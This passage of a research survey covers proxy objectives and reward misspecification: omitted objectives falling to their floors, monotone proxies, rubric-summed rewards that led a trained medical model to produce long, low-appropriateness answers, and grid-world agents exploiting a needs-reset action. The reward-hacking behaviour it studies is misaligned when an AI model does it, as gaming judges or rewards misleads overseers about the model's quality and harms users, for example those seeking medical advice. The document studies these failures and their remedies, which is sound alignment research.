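If the machine settles on an outcome, every omitted objective must be at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the machine could lower an omitted objective slightly, use the freed resources to raise an objective in the proxy, and get a higher proxy value. This holds for any strictly increasing proxy, so making the proxy concave doesn't prevent it.

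The harm an optimiser does by maximising the wrong utility depends on the person's true utility. Suppose helpfulness h and harmlessness s share a budget, h + s ≤ 10, and either can be negative. The person starts at (5, 5), and the proxy is helpfulness alone. The table shows her true utility for different minimum levels of harmlessness.

| True utility | Start (5, 5) | Floor 0: (10, 0) | Floor −2: (12, −2) | Floor −5: (15, −5) |
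|---|---|---|---|---|
| h + s | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2h + s | 15 | 20 | 22 | 25 |
| h + 2s | 15 | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| 2 − e^(−h) − e^(−s) | 1.99 | 1.00 | −5.39 | −146.41 |

With fixed floors the loss is always finite, because a monotone utility can't fall below its value when every objective is at its floor. We call the loss "unbounded" if a low enough floor can push utility below any level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss is unbounded for every proxy that omits an objective if and only if, ignoring the floors, the feasible outcomes with a utility of at least u form a compact (closed and bounded) set for every level u. Roughly, going far enough in any direction must lead to something infeasible or very bad. The last row of the table meets this condition, but the first row doesn't, because the person can trade harmlessness for helpfulness forever without any change in utility.

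They also give a sufficient condition that is easier to check. It requires that utility and cost are both sums of one term per objective, and that the marginal cost of each objective stays above some positive number. It also requires that, as an objective's score rises, its marginal utility divided by its marginal cost never rises and approaches zero. In the last row, this ratio is e^(−h) for helpfulness.

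Diminishing returns make unlimited loss possible, even though they sound like a cautious assumption. Under them, extra helpfulness soon becomes almost worthless, while each further point of lost harmlessness lowers utility at least as much as the one before.

If the compactness condition fails, at least one proxy avoids unlimited loss, but others may not. With utility h + 2s, optimising a helpfulness proxy lowers the person's utility by one more unit for each point the floor drops, while optimising a harmlessness proxy would make her better off.

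Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content platform whose true utility is the sum of its scores for advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four scores can sum to at most 100, so the best outcome is 5 on each, a total of 20. If the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement only, the optimiser scores about 7.1 on each of those and 0 on the others, a total of 14.1. In their simulation, true utility rises at first and then falls, so early results can make such a proxy look good.

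One remedy is to make the machine leave the omitted objectives unchanged, so that any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. This is difficult if nobody has a list of those objectives. Another remedy is to keep updating the proxy so that it contains the objectives with the most marginal utility per unit of resources used. At (2, 8) in the last row's example, a point of helpfulness adds about 400 times as much utility as a point of harmlessness, so helpfulness is a good proxy until the scores get close to (5, 5). Updating the proxy works only if the machine doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react.

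### What monotonicity does and doesn't protect

Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, makes the criticism that a proxy can include every objective and still be simpler than the true utility. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) take this up in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They assume that the feasible set is bounded and that the proxy and the true utility are both continuous and strictly increasing in every objective. For any point on the Pareto front, they construct such a proxy whose only maximum is at that point. A strong enough optimiser could therefore give the person her least favourite point on the front.

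In the running example, the user who judges answers by their lower score prefers D, at (4, 4), to A, at (9, 2). A strictly monotone proxy would never give her D, because D is dominated, but it could give her A if it put nearly all its weight on helpfulness. Monotonicity therefore rules out a mediocre answer but still allows one that is worse for her.

Cross and colleagues give the example of a restaurant agent that optimises for both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and has accurate data on each. Under some strictly increasing proxies, it would serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

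Monotonicity does rule out some disasters. In another of their examples, an agent controls two railway switches, and one of the four settings makes two trains crash. A proxy could match human values for three settings but rate the crash highest, so the optimiser would choose it. If the crash were worse than another setting on every objective, no monotone proxy could rate it highest.

These results show that bad proxies exist, but don't show that training is likely to produce them. The damage also depends on how strong the optimiser is. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, in its model, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe when it maximises a proxy specified in too little detail, but that a proxy can be useful if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. Cross and colleagues suggest quantilisers, which pick from the top fraction of options instead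 of always taking the best one.

### Checklists that add up

For questions that have no single correct answer, developers often train language models with a rubric, a checklist of criteria. A judge model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is usually a weighted sum of the verdicts. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines how this training affects medical advice.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with such a reward and measured its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria for each case, similar to those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on physician-written criteria kept out of training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. The same judge model scored both.

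After training, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with over 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. Two judge models that saw no rubric preferred the untrained model's answers in 66% and 94% of comparisons.

When the reward is a sum over criteria, the amount a criterion adds doesn't depend on how hard it is to meet. A correct decision about urgency might add as much reward as a reminder to drink water, which is much easier to write. The researchers tested for this incentive before training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

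They then changed how the reward combined the criteria:

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Whole checklist scored at once | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric (rewritten groups) | 36.8 | 35.0 |

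In the grouped version, a group counts only if the answer meets all its criteria. ProRubric, the researchers' own method, also rewrites each group as a single description and adds a condition that voids the group, such as delaying urgent care. With the larger Qwen3-8B, ProRubric scored 45.8 for appropriateness, compared with 29.5 for the weighted sum.

Changing the grouping but not the wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, which is good evidence that the sum was part of the problem. It is weaker evidence for any particular replacement, because nobody knows the shape of the judge's implicit utility function when it scores the whole checklist at once, and because partial credit for each group worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit.

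Grouping still adds the groups' scores together. Suppose a checklist has ten equally weighted criteria in two groups of five, and the critical criterion is in the first group. One answer meets all of the first group and none of the second, while another meets everything except the critical criterion. A plain sum scores these answers 0.5 and 0.9, while grouping scores both 0.5, so they only tie.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a stricter rule that sets the reward to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion. The second answer would then get zero. A weighted sum could also rank these two answers correctly if the critical criterion had a weight greater than the other nine combined. The alternative weights in the table didn't help, but they were only one set.

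No version of the reward brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's level. One reason is that the criteria barely covered unrequested material. Even ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training. This part of the failure seems to come more from an omitted objective than from a utility of the wrong shape, although shorter answers alone didn't fix it.

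The effect also varied by subject. Under the weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing.

### Criteria that depend on each other

Some criteria matter only if an answer meets another one first. Credit for using evidence, for instance, should depend on whether the evidence is accurate. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, represent such dependencies as a graph and discount a criterion's score when its prerequisite probably isn't met. With one prerequisite, the adjusted score is

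q = p × (r + (1 − r)λ),

where p is the judge's score for the criterion, r is the score for the prerequisite, and λ is the share of credit that remains if the prerequisite fails. Suppose evidence use scores 0.9, accuracy scores 0.1 and λ is 0.2, their value for a strong prerequisite. The adjusted score is 0.25, whereas a plain sum would count the full 0.9.

Qwen2.5-7B was trained with different rewards and tested on medical, writing and legal tasks. Its average score was 66.4 when the reward was a plain sum and 72.6 when credit was discounted for failed prerequisites. Removing all credit when a prerequisite failed gave only 64.0, even though it stopped unsupported credit completely. The judge sometimes wrongly marks a prerequisite as failed, and the strict rule then removes valid credit too.

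Lv and colleagues also tried writing each prerequisite into the criterion, as in the earlier example where "accurate detail" replaced "detail". With a plain sum, this raised the average to 69.9, a gain more than half as large as the discount's. They note that their method can't recover criteria missing from the rubric.

### Equal weights with unequal effects

Even when the true utility is a plain count of the criteria met, giving the criteria equal weights may not make them count equally in the reward. A judge may score answers that meet one criterion much higher than answers that don't, but make only a small distinction on another criterion. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that with K equally weighted criteria, meeting criterion k raises the average reward by Δₖ/K, where Δₖ is the gap between the judge's average scores for answers that do and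 don't meet it.

Suppose meeting one criterion adds 20 points before averaging, and meeting each of two others adds 4. An answer that meets only the first gains 20 points, while one that meets only the other two gains 8, so the answer that meets fewer criteria gets the higher reward.

Fan and colleagues' method clips every score to a range between a typical low score and a typical high score for the current set of answers. With Mistral-7B as the judge, this raised the share of answer sets ranked completely correctly from 75.3% to 77.2%. When they instead used the true labels to rescale the scores so that all the gaps were equal, the share fell to 70.3%, partly because dividing by a small gap magnifies the judge's errors on that criterion.

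Using a better judge made more difference than clipping. With Qwen3.6-27B, the raw scores ranked 84.9% of the sets correctly, and clipping raised this only to 85.4%. A ranking counts as correct if it follows the number of criteria met. This definition treats utility as a sum, so the test can't be used to check whether a sum is the right shape.

### Rewards with a ceiling

If strong optimisation of an open-ended reward is dangerous, a bounded reward might be safer. One candidate is a setpoint reward, which an agent earns by reducing its unmet needs. Keramati and Gutkin use this kind of reward to model animals. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested whether such a reward resists gaming.

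In the main task, an agent in a small grid world had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It earned a reward for finishing, plus a bonus for reducing three needs, which were to see new views, pick up objects and open doors. Each need ran from 0 to 1, started at 0.5 and grew at every step. The bonus was the fall in the sum of the squared needs, so an episode's total bonus could not exceed the starting sum, 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. Some agents also had an action that reset all their needs to zero.

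Without the reset action, 71 agents learned the task in 80 training runs, but only 2 learned it when the action was available. In a second task, all 20 agents learned without the action and none of 20 learned with it. The agents with the reset action kept their needs low but otherwise behaved almost at random.

The reward function still favoured solving the task. On 200 sampled layouts of the main task, an agent could earn at least 1.46 by using the reset action once or twice and also reaching the goal, whereas the trained agents earned about 0.7. A stronger optimiser should have found the better policy, so this experiment shows a learning failure more than a danger of strong optimisation. It also shows that capping what an agent can gain from a shortcut doesn't stop the shortcut from ruining its training.

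A large enough penalty for each press solved the problem. In one setting of the main task, 1 of 20 agents succeeded with no penalty, 3 with a penalty of 0.01 and all 20 with a penalty of 0.1.

The cap helped in some cases. When Metoyer gave an unlimited bonus for each event, all 20 agents exploited it by picking up objects about 297 times per episode. With a capped bonus and the same training settings, none did. But under different settings with fast-growing needs, 18 of 20 agents kept repeating rewarded actions despite the cap, even though solving the task would have given them more reward.

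### Errors of shape and errors of measurement

Exactly right scores would remove an error of measurement but not an error of shape. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) defines reward hacking in terms of measurement, as a model learning to cater to the judge used in training, and looks for it by comparing that judge's scores with a stronger judge's. The comparison could miss a model that meets nine easy criteria and fails the critical one, because both judges might agree on all ten verdicts.

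| Failure | Would exact scores prevent it? | Would a better shape prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| An omitted objective falls to its floor | No | No |
| A monotone proxy picks the user's least favourite point on the Pareto front | No | Yes |
| Easy criteria make up for a missed critical one | No | Yes, if failing the critical one can't be offset |
| A criterion earns credit without its prerequisite | No | Yes |
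| Unequal score gaps distort equal weights | Yes | Partly, by clipping |
| A reset action stops the agent from learning | Yes, if pressing it can't change the scores | No, a cap wasn't enough |

The medical experiment contained both kinds of error. Before training with the weighted sum, a judge from the same family as the training judge passed answers on about a quarter of the physicians' criteria where the independent judge failed them. After training, it passed them on nearly half. But coverage rose while appropriateness fell in the independent judge's scores, so the training judge's errors can't explain the whole decline.
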